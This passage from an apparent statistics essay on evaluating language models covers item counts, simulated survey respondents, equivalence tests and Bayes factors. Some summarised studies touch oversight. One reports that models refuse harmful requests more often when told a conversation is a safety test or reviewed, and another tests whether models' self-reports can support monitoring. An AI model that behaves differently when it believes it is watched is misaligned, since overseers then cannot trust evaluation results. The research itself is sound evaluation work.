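A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can have the same weakness even if it contains thousands of different items. Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic to test whether models had memorized the answers to a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by varying the names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on these 5,000 variants than on the originals, and the researchers argued that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

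The comparison uses 100 templates and 100 original problems, with only one version of each original. If a model solves 80% of the originals, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points when the problems are treated as a random sample. Matching each original with its own variants removes some of this error, but generating another 50,000 variants from the same templates would not reduce the rest.

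Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models and analysed the answers by template. For each model, they fitted the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁V + uⱼ

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a variant, and uⱼ is how much easier or harder template j is than average. If β₁ is negative, the model does worse on variants. A term like uⱼ is called a random intercept, and an equation that combines it with fixed effects is a mixed model.

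A random intercept allows for differences in difficulty between templates, but not for differences in the effect of rewording, which τ measures. Długosz and colleagues dealt with this by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of templates with replacement from the original 100 and refitted the equation, repeating this 2,000 times. Because each template kept all of its variants, the spread of the results also reflects differences in the effect between templates. Before adopting this method, they had fitted the equation once per model and found significant results for two more models, though one of those fits had failed technically.

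The difference between originals and variants was significant for 8 of the 20 models, before correction for testing 20 models. Chance alone would produce about one. Some models therefore probably have trouble with the variants, but the evidence is much weaker than 25 independent declines would be, because all 25 models answered versions of the same 100 problems. However, 100 templates may be too few to detect a modest decline in the other 12 models.

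The re-analysis also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues scored each problem by summing the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, which roughly counts their digits, and added this score to the equation. The difference between originals and variants was then no longer significant in four of the eight models. Testing more variants from the same templates would not have revealed this, because they would have had larger numbers too.

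Changing the format of the worked examples in the prompt helped separate the causes. The small model phi-2 still did significantly worse on variants when it explained its answers in ordinary language, but not when it wrote a short program to calculate them. This suggests that it struggled with arithmetic, not with working out what to calculate. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data, which is closer to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. All 20 models are fairly old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to larger current models.

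### Evaluations with too few items

Many evaluations have far fewer than 5,000 items. The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. In *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) consider these error bars acceptable for benchmarks with thousands of items, but find that they are usually much too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred.

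If a model solves all 30 problems in a test, the estimated variance p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. An exact calculation gives 88% to 100%. Repeating each problem a thousand times would show how reliably the model solves these 30, but not how often it would fail on new ones.

Even a large benchmark can have too few items to separate models with similar scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined a 2024 table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons.

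The three gaps lose significance only after correction. By a rough calculation, each has an uncorrected p-value between 0.01 and 0.03, so someone comparing only one of these pairs of models would have called the gap significant. Chandrahas also had only total scores, so he had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. Comparing them question by question is usually more sensitive, because both models tend to miss the hard ones, so three is an upper limit on the number of gaps that are not significant. Still, with independent samples of questions and scores near 90%, detecting a gap of 0.8 points with 80% power takes about 23,000 questions. With 500 questions, the gap would have to be more than 5 points.

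Repeated sampling is also cheap only when answers are short. In an agent task, a model may work for hours, running programs and reading their output, before it produces a single result. Detecting a one-point difference from a rate of 50% takes 39,200 runs in each of two conditions, which costs about $784,000 at $10 a run. These evaluations still have low statistical power, and they often have few distinct tasks as well.

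### Simulated participants

Some social scientists now use models in place of human participants. They describe a person in the prompt, with details such as age and education, and ask the model to answer as that person would. The items are the survey questions or experimental scenarios, and the draws are simulated people. The researcher can generate as many of these people as she likes.

This gives her control over the p-value. Suppose that changing a question has no effect on people but moves the model's answers from 50% to 52%. With 9,800 simulated people per condition, she has an 80% chance of a significant result. With 100,000 per condition, a two-point difference gives a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. This is excellent evidence that the change affects the model, but it isn't evidence of an effect on people, because the experiment included none.

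Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with a question to which 40% of people and 60% of simulated people would answer yes. With six or fewer simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. From about 18 onwards, it is too narrow to contain 40%, and more answers only narrow it further around 60%.

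Huang and colleagues propose limiting the number of simulated answers. The researcher collects similar questions that real people have already answered and checks how often intervals from k simulated answers contain the human average. She then uses the largest k for which the intervals miss that average no more than a chosen share of the time, both at that k and at every smaller one. For a yes-or-no question, Huang and colleagues interpret this k as the number of human respondents the model is worth. If a model is worth 50 people, a simulated sample of 100,000 should carry about as much weight as a survey of 50.

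*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) shows how a model's bias can increase the number of simulated people a researcher needs to detect an effect. Let Δ be the smallest effect she wants to detect and b the model's bias. In the worst case, the bias hides part of the effect and leaves only Δ − |b|. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones, she then needs (Δ/(Δ − |b|))² times as many simulated people as real ones. With an effect of 5 points and a bias of 4, that is 25 times. If the bias is as large as the effect, no sample is large enough. A bias in the other direction can produce an effect that people do not show.

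Such effects seem to be common. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, but where the original study found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time. Only about 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size. The final version covered 156 experiments and three models, and the share of unexpected significant effects ranged from 68% to 83% across models.

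In Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li attributes the excess to repeated calls reaching essentially the same model, which makes the differences between groups larger and the variation within them smaller. Less variation makes a difference of a given size easier to detect. Oversized samples are not the obvious explanation for the excess. Some of the original studies may also have missed real effects because they had too few participants, so the unexpected results may not all be wrong.

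A model that usually gets the direction right can still be a poor substitute for people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain that researchers can use simulated answers without correction only if the model did not see the scenarios in training and its errors are unrelated to the variables under study. Suppose a model slightly overestimates how much one party's supporters give to charity and slightly underestimates how much the other's give. The errors may average zero, but the estimated gap between the parties is still wrong. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

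They prefer to combine simulated answers with human ones. One method estimates an average as

θ̂ = Ȳ − λ(f̄ₙ − f̄_N)

Here Ȳ is the average answer of n real people, f̄ₙ is the model's average prediction for the same people, and f̄_N is its average prediction for N simulated people from the same population. The weight λ depends on how well the model predicts the human answers. Any general bias in the model affects both predictions equally and cancels out.

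Simulated people add little to the effective sample size in this formula. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones raised it to at most 11,275. A larger N makes only f̄_N more precise, so for a simple average the effective sample size cannot exceed n/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and the human answers. A gain of 13% implies a correlation of roughly 0.35, at which even unlimited simulated decisions would bring the total to only about 11,400.

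Newer models have not removed the need for human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with real survey respondents. The best model scored 0.81 for resemblance to the respondents, while a statistical formula fitted to other respondents scored 0.82 and real answers from the same people scored 0.89. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) tried 252 ways of simulating answers to two psychological questionnaires and found that defensible choices of set-up could change the conclusion about how well the simulation matched people. To show that a simulation is close enough, a researcher needs human answers and an equivalence test, which tests whether a difference is smaller than a stated margin.

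### More items, grouped analysis and more models

The simplest correct analysis treats items, not draws, as the observations. The researcher with 20 harmful requests can calculate the change in refusal rate for each request and run an ordinary t-test on the 20 changes. The spread of those changes includes both the variation between requests and the sampling error, so she doesn't have to estimate τ and σ separately.

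More complicated designs need a mixed model, or standard errors that treat all responses to the same item as a group. Chandrahas cites Evan Miller's finding that grouped standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. In that case, the usual analysis overstates the effective sample size at least ninefold.

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, ran an experiment much like the one with the hint and grouped the responses by prompt in their regressions. They told four models that a conversation was a safety test and measured refusals in English and five Indian languages. The dataset has 47,880 responses but only 399 different prompts, 199 of them harmful. Each model answered every prompt once in each language under each of five conditions, one without a note and four with different notes about monitoring or testing.

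The explicit test note raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points on average. Refusals rose in all 24 combinations of model and language, significantly in 23. Two of the other notes said that the company logged the responses, but only one added that a safety team would review them. Refusals were 4.6 points higher with that addition (95% interval 3.6 to 5.7). The researchers could estimate this smaller effect fairly precisely because they had 199 harmful requests, not because they had taken many draws from each.

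Their check on the scoring shows how a few prompts can dominate a result. Another language model decided which responses were refusals, and a native speaker reviewed 320 of its decisions in each Indian language. In Telugu the reviewer disagreed with 68 of them, but 46 of those disagreements came from four prompts. Counting all 68 as independent errors would give a misleading estimate of how often the scoring fails on a new prompt.

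Grouping cannot compensate for items that are too similar. The variance formula assumes a random sample from the population of interest, but evaluators often write the items themselves or take them from a single dataset. If all 20 harmful requests concern drugs, τ describes the variation among drug requests, and an interval based on it is too narrow for harmful requests in general. One way to get a random sample, described by Hullman and colleagues, is to list everything that may vary in a scenario, such as the number of players in a game and the money at stake, and then choose combinations at random. The conclusion then applies to all the combinations on the list, but not to scenarios outside it.

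Good items take time to write and check, so it can still be sensible to take many draws from each. If a new item costs cᵢ and a draw costs c_d, the most efficient number of draws per condition is

r = (σ/τ) × √(cᵢ/c_d)

With σ at 50 points, τ at 10, items at $5 and draws at one cent, this gives about 110 draws. At the price Acharyya and colleagues paid, it gives about 3,500. Beyond the number for a given price, the researcher would do better to spend the money on new items.

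The same reasoning applies to models. If the effect of a test note varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, a random sample of four models gives a 95% interval of about plus or minus 8 points for the average effect across models, however many prompts they answer. Garg and colleagues' four models were not a random sample either. Two are from the Qwen family, and all four have between 24 and 72 billion parameters. Their agreement is encouraging, but it is limited evidence about much larger models or models that reason at length before answering.

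Two runs of the same training method can produce models that behave differently, because training starts from random weights and usually presents the data in random order. If a researcher trains one model with a method and one without it, a million draws from each will show whether those two models differ, but not whether the method caused the difference. To find that out, she has to train more models and measure how much those trained the same way differ.

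## Testing against a margin instead of zero

With enough draws, a researcher who tests the exact-zero null will nearly always find that two conditions differ, which she could have assumed beforehand. She usually wants to know whether they differ by enough to matter. To test this, she has to name a margin, the smallest difference that would matter (psychologists call it the smallest effect size of interest). *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) gives the example of a school district considering a reading app. Before the trial, the district decides that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licence fees and teachers' time. It can then test whether the gain is smaller or larger than 0.2.

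Testing against a margin is older than the term "crud factor". *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (Hait, 2026) cites a 1954 paper in which Hodges and Lehmann distinguished statistical from "material" significance. In 1987 Schuirmann described the now standard procedure for showing that a difference is small, which he developed to compare versions of a drug. In 1999 Murphy and Myors developed tests for whether a difference is larger than a margin.

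### The equivalence test and the minimum-effect test

Write Δ for the true difference between two conditions and m for the margin. An equivalence test can show that the difference is smaller than the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, so researchers often abbreviate it to TOST:

- The lower test has the null hypothesis Δ ≤ −m.
- The upper test has the null hypothesis Δ ≥ m.

If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that Δ lies between −m and m. With an observed difference d and standard error SE, both tests reject when (d + m)/SE is above 1.645 and (d − m)/SE is below −1.645. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in a single tail. Running two tests needs no correction because Δ cannot be both above m and below −m, so at most one null hypothesis is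 true, and the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 5%.

A minimum-effect test can show that the difference is larger than the margin. Its null hypothesis is −m ≤ Δ ≤ m, which the researcher rejects if the confidence interval lies entirely above m or entirely below −m. A 95% interval is the safe choice because she could wrongly reject the null in either direction. PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing*, a chapter of an online statistics course, uses a 90% interval for both equivalence and minimum-effect tests. With that interval, the false positive rate of a minimum-effect test is about 5% if the margin is wide compared with the standard error, but it approaches 10% as the margin shrinks towards zero.

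With a single margin, at most one of the two tests can succeed, and sometimes neither does. PsyTeachR gives an example from a replication of a study on whether misleading visual cues change how much people eat. The two groups ate 197 and 260 calories on average, a difference of 63 that is clearly not zero. The replicators cared about differences at least half as large as the original study's, which made the margin 57 calories. The 90% interval runs from about 42 to 84 calories, so it includes the margin and neither test succeeds. The cues made some difference, but it is unclear whether that difference was at least half as large as in the original study.

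### 12.0% against 12.4%

Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 12.0% of the time, and 12.4% of the time when the researcher adds a sentence to the prompt. With a million draws per condition, the standard error of the difference is 0.046 percentage points. The usual test gives a z of about 8.6, which is overwhelming evidence that the difference is not zero.

With a margin of one point, the same data show that the two conditions are equivalent, because the 90% interval, from 0.32 to 0.48 points, lies well inside the range from −1 to 1. With a margin of 0.1 points, the minimum-effect test succeeds, because the whole 95% interval, from 0.31 to 0.49, lies above 0.1. These results are compatible, since the difference is more than a tenth of a point and less than one point.

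If the observed rates stayed the same, smaller samples would give these results:

| Draws per condition | z against zero | 90% interval (points) | 95% interval (points) | Smaller than 1 point? | Larger than 0.1 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.39 | −1.30 to 2.10 | −1.63 to 2.43 | unresolved | unresolved |
| 20,000 | 1.22 | −0.14 to 0.94 | −0.24 to 1.04 | yes | unresolved |
| 100,000 | 2.73 | 0.16 to 0.64 | 0.11 to 0.69 | yes | yes |
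| 1,000,000 | 8.64 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 0.31 to 0.49 | yes | yes |

With 2,000 draws, the usual test gives a p-value of 0.70, and a careless researcher might report that the sentence makes no difference. The equivalence test prevents this mistake. Its 90% interval is 3.4 points wide, too wide to fit within a two-point range even if the two observed rates were identical. Showing equivalence at one point would take at least about 5,800 draws per condition. A small sample therefore makes equivalence harder to show, whereas in the usual test it makes a non-significant result more likely.

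Extra draws also have a different effect. For a positive difference, the statistic that compares it with the margin is

z = √n × (d − m)/σ

where σ² is the sum of the variances of a single draw in each condition. In the usual test m is zero, so z tends to plus or minus infinity for any real difference. With a margin, z tends to minus infinity if the true difference is below m and to plus infinity if it is above. The researcher cannot know in advance which will happen, and more draws make the right answer more likely. The only exception is a true difference exactly equal to the margin, which no number of draws would resolve.

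An equivalence test needs far more draws when the true difference is close to the margin. If the true rates are 12.0% and 12.4%, a test with a margin of one point has 80% power with about 36,800 draws per condition. For the same power, it needs 1.3 million with a margin of 0.5 points and about 132 million with a margin of 0.41 points.

Hait shows that no cleverer analysis could make up for a small sample. The result depends on λ, the margin divided by the standard error. Suppose the researcher has a margin of one point but would be content to tell differences of at most 0.5 points from differences of at least 1.5. She can mistake a small difference for a large one or a large one for a small one. For large samples, the worst-case rates of these two errors add up to at least

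2 × [1 − Φ(ελ)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ε is 0.5, because the two groups of differences each lie half a margin away from m. With 2,000 draws λ is about 0.97, so the two error rates add up to at least 63% whatever method she uses. Someone who ignored the data and always gave the same answer would score 100%.

Hait also examines what happens when researchers test many effects of different sizes against zero. A researcher might test many prompt changes, 90% of which raise the refusal rate by 0.2 points, from 12.0% to 12.2%, and 10% of which raise it by 3 points. With 100 draws per condition, about 83% of her significant results are trivial 0.2-point effects, because the test can hardly detect either size of effect. With 10,000 draws, it detects almost all the large effects and few of the small ones, so the trivial share falls to 39%. With a million draws, it detects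 nearly all of both, and the trivial share rises to 90%, the same as among all the changes she tested.

### Claims that a compressed model is as good as the original

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits and describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. This is a claim of equivalence, but few developers test it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance or the item-by-item results a reader would need to run the test.

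In one of Singh's own experiments, two methods of compressing the same model differed by only 0.58 points in accuracy on 1,000 arithmetic problems. But one version was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the problems, and these disagreements nearly cancelled. When both versions answer the same items, the variance of the difference depends on this disagreement rate, p_d, and not on how hard the items are. Singh calculates the number of items needed as

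n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × p_d / m²

For a margin of two points, this formula gives 2,730 problems, nearly three times as many as the experiment used. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple that requirement. These figures are too low for the 80% power that Singh intends. If the true difference is zero, the formula gives each one-sided test 80% power, but both tests must reject their null hypotheses, which happens only about 60% of the time. For 80% power overall, the 0.84 in the formula should be 1.28, which raises the requirement for a two-point margin to about 3,780 problems. The requirement grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin.

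A successful equivalence test shows equivalence only on the quantity tested. Singh compared 1,707 pairs of scores for compressed models and their originals, taken from published evaluations. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they answered different items correctly. A user who needs the compressed model to give the same answers should also set a margin for the disagreement rate.

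### Asking models about their own computation

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used an equivalence test to find out whether language models can report changes to their own internal state. Several methods of overseeing AI systems rely on what models say about their own reasoning, so it matters whether such reports contain any information. Ferrara gave eight open models (0.5 to 15 billion parameters) questions from standard benchmarks and asked whether their computation had changed. Ferrara had altered the numbers at one point inside the network in some trials and changed nothing in matching sham trials.

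The measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher detection score in an altered trial than in its paired sham trial, with ties counting as half. Perfect detection gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A model that always gives the same answer also gets 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

The AUROC was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, all from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. A separate experiment with all eight models yielded only 508 usable pairs. It showed no detection overall, but its confidence interval was about 19 times as wide on the same scale, so the precise result does not extend to the other six models.

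The interval from the larger experiment excluded chance. A researcher testing the exact-zero null would therefore have announced that models can detect changes to their own computation, on the strength of an advantage of 0.07 percentage points. Ferrara expected this problem with so many trials and tested for equivalence instead, but without choosing a margin. Normally a researcher picks a margin and sees whether both one-sided tests reject. Ferrara inverted this procedure to find the smallest margin at which they would:

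smallest margin = (AUROC − 0.5) + z × SE

with z equal to 1.645 for the 5% level. The data exclude an advantage of 0.15 percentage points or more with p below 0.0001, and one of 0.11 points or more with p below 0.05. They do not exclude 0.10 points, where the p-value is 0.081. Ferrara preferred this form because it tells readers how tightly the data limit the effect, and because it takes the choice of margin out of the experimenter's hands. Nobody can then suspect that the author picked a margin generous enough to pass.

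The bound is so tight partly because the answers hardly varied. In the experiment with all eight models, Qwen almost always reported no change and Mistral almost always reported a change, whether or not there had been one. If the models had answered yes and no equally often and at random, 11,216 pairs would have given a standard error of about 0.33 points. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.02 points. A broken experiment could have produced an equally tight bound around 0.5 if the models had ignored the question or the alteration had no effect. Ferrara needed other evidence to rule out these explanations.

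One check was a positive control, a case where the correct result is known to be large. Ferrara trained a copy of the Qwen model to report alterations and tested it on 100 kinds that it had not seen in training. The trained copy detected all 100, with no false alarms in 100 sham trials. The questions and scoring can therefore register a very strong signal, though not necessarily a faint one.

The other check was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state. The probe distinguished altered from sham trials it had not trained on with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, against 50% for guessing. In later layers, closer to the answer, it made no errors on the 48 test cases. Ferrara also shuffled the labels and retrained the probe 200 times per model, and it never did as well. The alteration therefore left a clear trace that the models could in principle have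 reported.

The 0.15-point bound accounts for sampling error only. Ferrara dropped pairs that contained unreadable answers. Counting an unreadable answer as a failure to detect anything moves the estimate by 32 times its own size, to below chance. By a rough calculation, the AUROC would then be about 0.48, two points from chance and far outside the bound. The real uncertainty is therefore much larger than 0.15 points, and more trials would not reduce it. The shift does not suggest that the models can detect alterations, because it occurs when alterations make more answers unreadable.

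The result also applies only to the yes-or-no answers. Ferrara asked the models how confident they were, and Qwen's average confidence was 0.62 in altered trials and 0.86 in sham trials. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.647, although its yes-or-no answers in the same trials never changed.

### A bound taken from the data

An equivalence test will succeed on any dataset if the margin is wide enough. In the example of 12.0% and 12.4%, the margin must be at least about 0.48 points with a million draws and 2.1 points with 2,000. If a researcher sets the margin from the data, the test cannot fail, so its success is no evidence that the difference is negligible.

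Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, call such figures "exclusion bounds". They studied the effects of replacing a model that grades research proposals with a newer version, and tested whether the two versions would agree more closely if both received the same background facts. The facts changed the gap between the versions by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data excluded an effect of 0.143 or more. Zhang and Yang decline to call this equivalence, because they derived the bound from the data instead of specifying beforehand how large an effect would matter.

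Their distinction is most useful for weak results. A replication with 33 proposals produced an estimate of −0.08 standard deviations and a bound of 0.427. Reporting only that the result was "equivalent within 0.427" would make an uninformative experiment sound like a finding. Zhang and Yang say readers should treat the result as inconclusive, because the bound is wider than any defensible margin.

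An exclusion bound can still support a claim of equivalence if the reader has a margin chosen independently of the result. Someone who had already decided that an AUROC below 0.51 is useless for monitoring could conclude from Ferrara's bound that the models' reports are useless for that purpose, subject to the problem of unreadable answers. The margin needs to come first because it is easy to find reasons why 0.15 points is negligible after seeing that the data exclude anything larger.

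*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a margin of five points for differences among eight models that it groups together, and repeats the test at three and seven. The argument for five is that the gap between these models and another group is 30 to 48 points. That gap comes from the same study, so the margin is not entirely independent of the data, but it is still possible for the test to fail at five points.

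### Passing the test by never responding

An equivalence test can also succeed for a reason unrelated to the researcher's claim. For example, researchers who simulate human participants may test whether the simulated effect of a treatment equals the human effect, within a margin. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) point out in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* that if the human effect is small, a simulation that never responds to any treatment will pass.

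Such a simulation always predicts an effect of zero. If the human study found an effect b with a standard error SE, this prediction passes whenever

|b| + 1.645 × SE < m

A researcher can check this from the human data before running the simulation. In one experiment, people learned that 79% of Americans think the public should try to fight global warming. This changed their intention to speak up about the issue by 0.007 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.028. The left side comes to 0.053, which is below the chosen margin of 0.10, so a prediction of zero was certain to pass. Shao and colleagues tested four effects on intentions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed on three, including this one, while a prediction of zero would have passed on all four.

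The same message changed people's beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed the simulated people's beliefs by only 0.065. The model matched the human effect on intentions, which was close to zero, but missed most of the effect on beliefs.

Shao and colleagues also re-examined GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from a collection of survey experiments. At a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed in 58 comparisons, and a prediction of zero would also have passed in 42 of them. A simulation with no response to treatment and the same amount of noise as GPT-4 would have passed in about 61. The number of passes is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 responds to treatments. The evidence that it does comes from the 16 comparisons in which GPT-4 passed and a prediction of zero failed. A simulation with no response would have produced fewer than two such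 comparisons.

Shao and colleagues recommend adding a response control, which tests whether the simulation changes in the expected direction where it should. It serves the same purpose as Ferrara's positive control. In the global warming experiment, people who had most underestimated public support should revise their beliefs the most, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed this pattern. Adding simulated participants cannot replace such a control or make up for a small human study. At a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, the human study needs about 540 people per group before any independent simulation could pass.

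### Bayes factors and Lindley's paradox

Some statisticians keep the exact-zero null but weigh the evidence with a Bayes factor. The Bayes factor BF₀₁ is the probability of the data if the null hypothesis is true divided by their probability if the alternative is true. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as likely under the null as under the alternative. Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor can count as evidence for the null as well as against it.

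To calculate it, a researcher has to say which differences she would expect if the null were false. A common choice is the unit-information prior, a bell curve centred on zero that contains as much information as a single observation. Here an observation is one draw from each condition, so the prior variance is σ². Under the null, the observed difference d follows a bell curve with variance σ²/n. Under the alternative, the true difference varies too, and the variance of d is σ² + σ²/n. The ratio of the two probability densities at d is

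BF₀₁ = √(1 + n) × exp[ −z² / (2(1 + 1/n)) ]

which is the formula in *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025). For large n it simplifies to

BF₀₁ ≈ √n × exp(−z²/2)

The p-value depends only on z, but the Bayes factor also depends on √n. A z of 3 gives a p-value of 0.003 at any sample size. With 100 draws per condition, the Bayes factor is about 0.11, or 9 to 1 against the null. With a million draws it is about 11, or 11 to 1 in favour of the null. Statisticians call this conflict Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) explains that, however small the p-value, a large enough sample can make the Bayes factor favour the null by any amount.

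In a huge sample, a Bayes factor can favor the null even when z is 3. The observed difference is then tiny, and the null predicts it far better than an alternative that spreads its probability over differences as large as 20 or 40 points. Bayes factors seem to solve the problem of trivial but significant results, because the z needed to reach a given Bayes factor against the null rises as the sample grows.

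The paradox requires z to stay the same while n increases. As *Bayesian and frequentist approaches to resonance searches* (2019) notes, the observed effect then has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Going from 100 draws to a million, it would have to become a hundred times smaller. A real difference does not do this. If the true difference is Δ, then z is about √n × Δ/σ, and substituting this gives

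BF₀₁ ≈ √n × exp(−nΔ²/2σ²)

The exponential shrinks much faster than √n grows, so for any fixed difference other than zero the Bayes factor eventually falls towards zero. For rates of 12.0% and 12.4%:

| Draws per condition | p-value | BF₀₁ | Odds from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 42 | 42 to 1 for the null |
| 20,000 | 0.22 | 67 | 67 to 1 for the null |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 7.6 | 8 to 1 for the null |
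| 200,000 | 0.0001 | 0.26 | 4 to 1 against the null |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 16 trillion to 1 against the null |

The result becomes significant at the 5% level with about 51,000 draws. The Bayes factor starts to favor the alternative with about 160,000, so using it delays the rejection of the null but doesn't prevent it. The extra draws cost about $2 at the price Acharyya and colleagues paid.

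The length of the delay depends on the prior. For these rates, the unit-information prior has a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, which is far too wide for the effect of one added sentence. If the researcher expects differences of about one point and uses that as the standard deviation, the same 100,000 draws give odds of nearly 6 to 1 against the null instead of 8 to 1 for it.

### Significance levels that fall with sample size

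A researcher can get much the same result without Bayes factors by using a stricter significance level for larger samples. With the unit-information prior, BF₀₁ falls below 1 when z exceeds √(ln n), which corresponds to a significance level of about 3% with 100 draws, 0.2% with 10,000 and 0.02% with a million. *Bayesian hypothesis tests with diffuse priors* (2017) derives levels of this kind and notes that letting the level fall to zero as the sample grows resolves Lindley's paradox, because the two approaches then agree.

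Lowering the significance level as the sample grows is useful when the true effect could plausibly be exactly zero. For example, a researcher may want to know whether chat software strips a trailing space from prompts. If it does, the space has no effect on the responses, but a test at the usual 5% level will still give a false alarm 5% of the time, however many responses are sampled. With a falling level, false alarms become rarer as the sample grows.

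Lowering the significance level as n grows does not help with differences that are real but trivial. The cutoff grows only like √(ln n), while the z of a real difference grows like √n. With a million draws per condition and rates near 12%, an observed difference of 0.17 percentage points still counts against the null. With 100 million, 0.02 points is enough. To keep differences below some fixed size m from ever becoming significant, the cutoff would have to grow as fast as √n, to at least m√n/σ. That amounts to comparing the observed difference with m, so the researcher would still have to choose a margin.

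Bayesian methods work well once they include a margin. *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) points out that replacing the exact null with an interval avoids the paradox. In *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), Sadeqi Azer, Khashabi and colleagues recommend that language-processing researchers decide whether to claim that two systems differ or that one is better by at least some margin, such as one percentage point. For a claim about a margin, they calculate the probability that the true difference exceeds it, given the data and a prior. In the example of 12.0% and 12.4%, if all differences were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true difference is smaller than one point is about 63% with 2,000 draws and practically 100% with a million.

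## When a small difference matters for safety

A difference can look negligible on a statistical scale and still do a lot of harm. Suppose an update raises the share of a model's responses that are harmful from 0.10% to 0.11%. A common effect size for comparing two proportions is Cohen's h, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

h = 2 arcsin √p₂ − 2 arcsin √p₁

An h of 0.2 is small by Cohen's convention. The update has an h of only about 0.003, yet it makes harmful responses 10% more common. To count as even a small effect, it would have to raise the rate from 0.10% to 1.7%. According to *Benchmarks*, a chapter of an online statistics text, Cohen called his cut-offs arbitrary and offered them as a last resort for fields with no guidance of their own.

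A rough measure of what the update does is

extra harm = exposure × rise in the rate × harm per case

where exposure is the number of occasions on which a deployed model could show the behaviour. An evaluation usually estimates only the rise in the rate. Very large samples are useful here, because detecting this rise with 80% power takes about 1.6 million draws from each version.

### Exposure

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A change to its models that caused one extra harmful case per 100,000 users each week would cause 12,000 extra cases a week, or more than 600,000 a year. An evaluation with 100,000 draws per condition would show one extra case on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

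Developers have begun to publish such rates. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampled about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series and had another model grade the final response in each. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
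|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of hateful responses more than doubled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, but Cohen's h is only 0.013. By a rough calculation, the graders found about 36 hateful responses in 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and 273 in 700,000 with GPT-5.4, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The fall in the rate of self-harm responses is based on only about 10 cases with GPT-5.2 and 26 with GPT-5.4, and chance could easily have produced it.

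If the hate figures held across a billion responses a day, the rise would add about 212,000 hateful ones. The real number could be quite different because the sample covers only the versions that reason before answering and excludes business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments.

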